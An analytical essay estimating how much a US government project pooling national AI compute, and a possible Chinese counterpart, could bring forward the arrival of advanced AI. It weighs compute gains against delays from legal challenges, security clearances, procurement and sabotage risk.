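### What pooling American compute would add

A congressional commission on relations with China recommended in 2024 that the United States fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much compute such a project could gather. They assumed it would take over most private AI compute and spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme at its peak.

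Their calculation has three steps.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware. Each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.
2. It uses all the chips for one training run that lasts 100 days, with the chips working at 40% of their maximum speed.
3. The run then uses about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second method, based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales, gives 27 million H100-equivalent chips and 3 × 10^29 operations.

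From these results, they conclude that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known when they wrote.

Private companies would probably reach 2 × 10^29 operations too. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's level in early 2025, it would reach that size around August 2029, about 20 months after the national project. If it grew fivefold a year, which is closer to the trend since 2020, it would do so at the end of 2028, only a year after the project.

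Part of that advantage is already gone. The calculation depends on three years of spending at Apollo's level, but the government has not started. The four largest technology companies plan to invest about three times that much in 2026 alone. More government money would mostly raise the price of chips that companies already want to buy.

The main thing a government could still add is control over existing chips. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that a company could use only 10–40% of the existing supply for a training run spread across several sites. With compute growing fourfold a year, a gain of four to five times equals 12 to 14 months of growth.

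It would bring advanced AI forward by less than that, because better methods also drive progress. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, having 4.5 times as many chips is equivalent to about seven months of growth. Gan's equation produces a similar result for the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. With 4.5 times the research compute, research runs 2.1 times as fast, and the period shrinks from 18 months to 10.8. If only six months of that period remained when the project began, the project would save about three months.

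The gain from merging happens only once, because afterwards the project's compute would grow no faster than the supply of new chips. Engineers also have to test new methods on smaller runs before starting a much bigger one. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A single site for the whole run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could find that much power by giving the project priority, though the companies could also spread the work among the data centres they already own in many places.

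### How a state takeover could lose time

The government might not need to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. If a government project took most of the chips, nobody else would have enough for a frontier training run. It is unclear whether courts would allow this without a new law, and companies could sue while the project was starting up.

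A government project could also lose many researchers because of security checks. A top-secret clearance often takes several months, and people who aren't American citizens usually can't get one. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them would have to leave the project or work on less sensitive parts of it. Others might refuse to work for the government. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire.

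Ordinary government purchasing is slow as well. The Pentagon asked for bids on a $10 billion cloud-computing contract in July 2018. It chose Microsoft 15 months later, cancelled the contract in 2021 after Amazon sued, and signed replacement contracts in December 2022. A president could suspend many purchasing rules in an emergency, as governments did during the Second World War and the pandemic, but only if Congress and the courts allowed it.

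A single project might also choose the wrong technical approach. It could split its chips among teams trying different methods, but four or five equal teams would each have about as much compute as a leading company has now. The project would then lose most of the benefit of pooling, though the teams could still share results.

Some delays would be deliberate. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board that can block the training of new models, and checkpoints where developers must show that it is safe to continue. Foreign governments might cause others. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think an American national project would probably increase the risk of war, and describe how countries might sabotage a rival's AI development. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, but their concern is reasonable even if one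 rejects that proposal. A single project would give an attacker a clearer target than several companies.

The table shows how quickly a difficult start could use up the gain from pooling. It uses Gan's equation and assumes the project has 4.5 times the compute once it is running properly.

| Start of the project | Time from Automated Coder to TED-AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 10.8 months | 7.2 months |
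| Research at half its old speed for 6 months | 13.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Research at half its old speed for 12 months | 16.7 months | 1.3 months |
| No research for 12 months | 18.2 months | None |

A government could avoid much of the disruption by sending extra chips to one leading company and leaving its managers and staff in place. That company's rivals would object strongly, because they would lose their chips to a competitor.

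### How far could the date move?

There is perhaps a 5% chance that the United States will pool most of its frontier compute in one project before 2030. The current administration wants private companies to lead, and would probably change its mind only after a war scare or a Chinese breakthrough. If such a project saved three months on average, a 5% chance of it would bring the mean date of advanced AI forward by less than a week.

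China could gain more from a merger because it is behind. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.3-fold difference. A Chinese project that pooled four to five times the compute of the country's leading developer might therefore catch up with the American leader. Outsiders don't know how China's chips are divided among its companies, so the gain could be much smaller. Even a successful merger would mostly change who leads, but it could also frighten American developers into dropping precautions.

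If a rival's breakthrough led developers to abandon their precautions, they could save only the time those precautions add. In 2026 the leading companies' voluntary halts lasted weeks, so without them advanced AI would probably arrive no more than a month or two earlier. If developers later agreed to much longer delays, abandoning them could bring the date forward by more.
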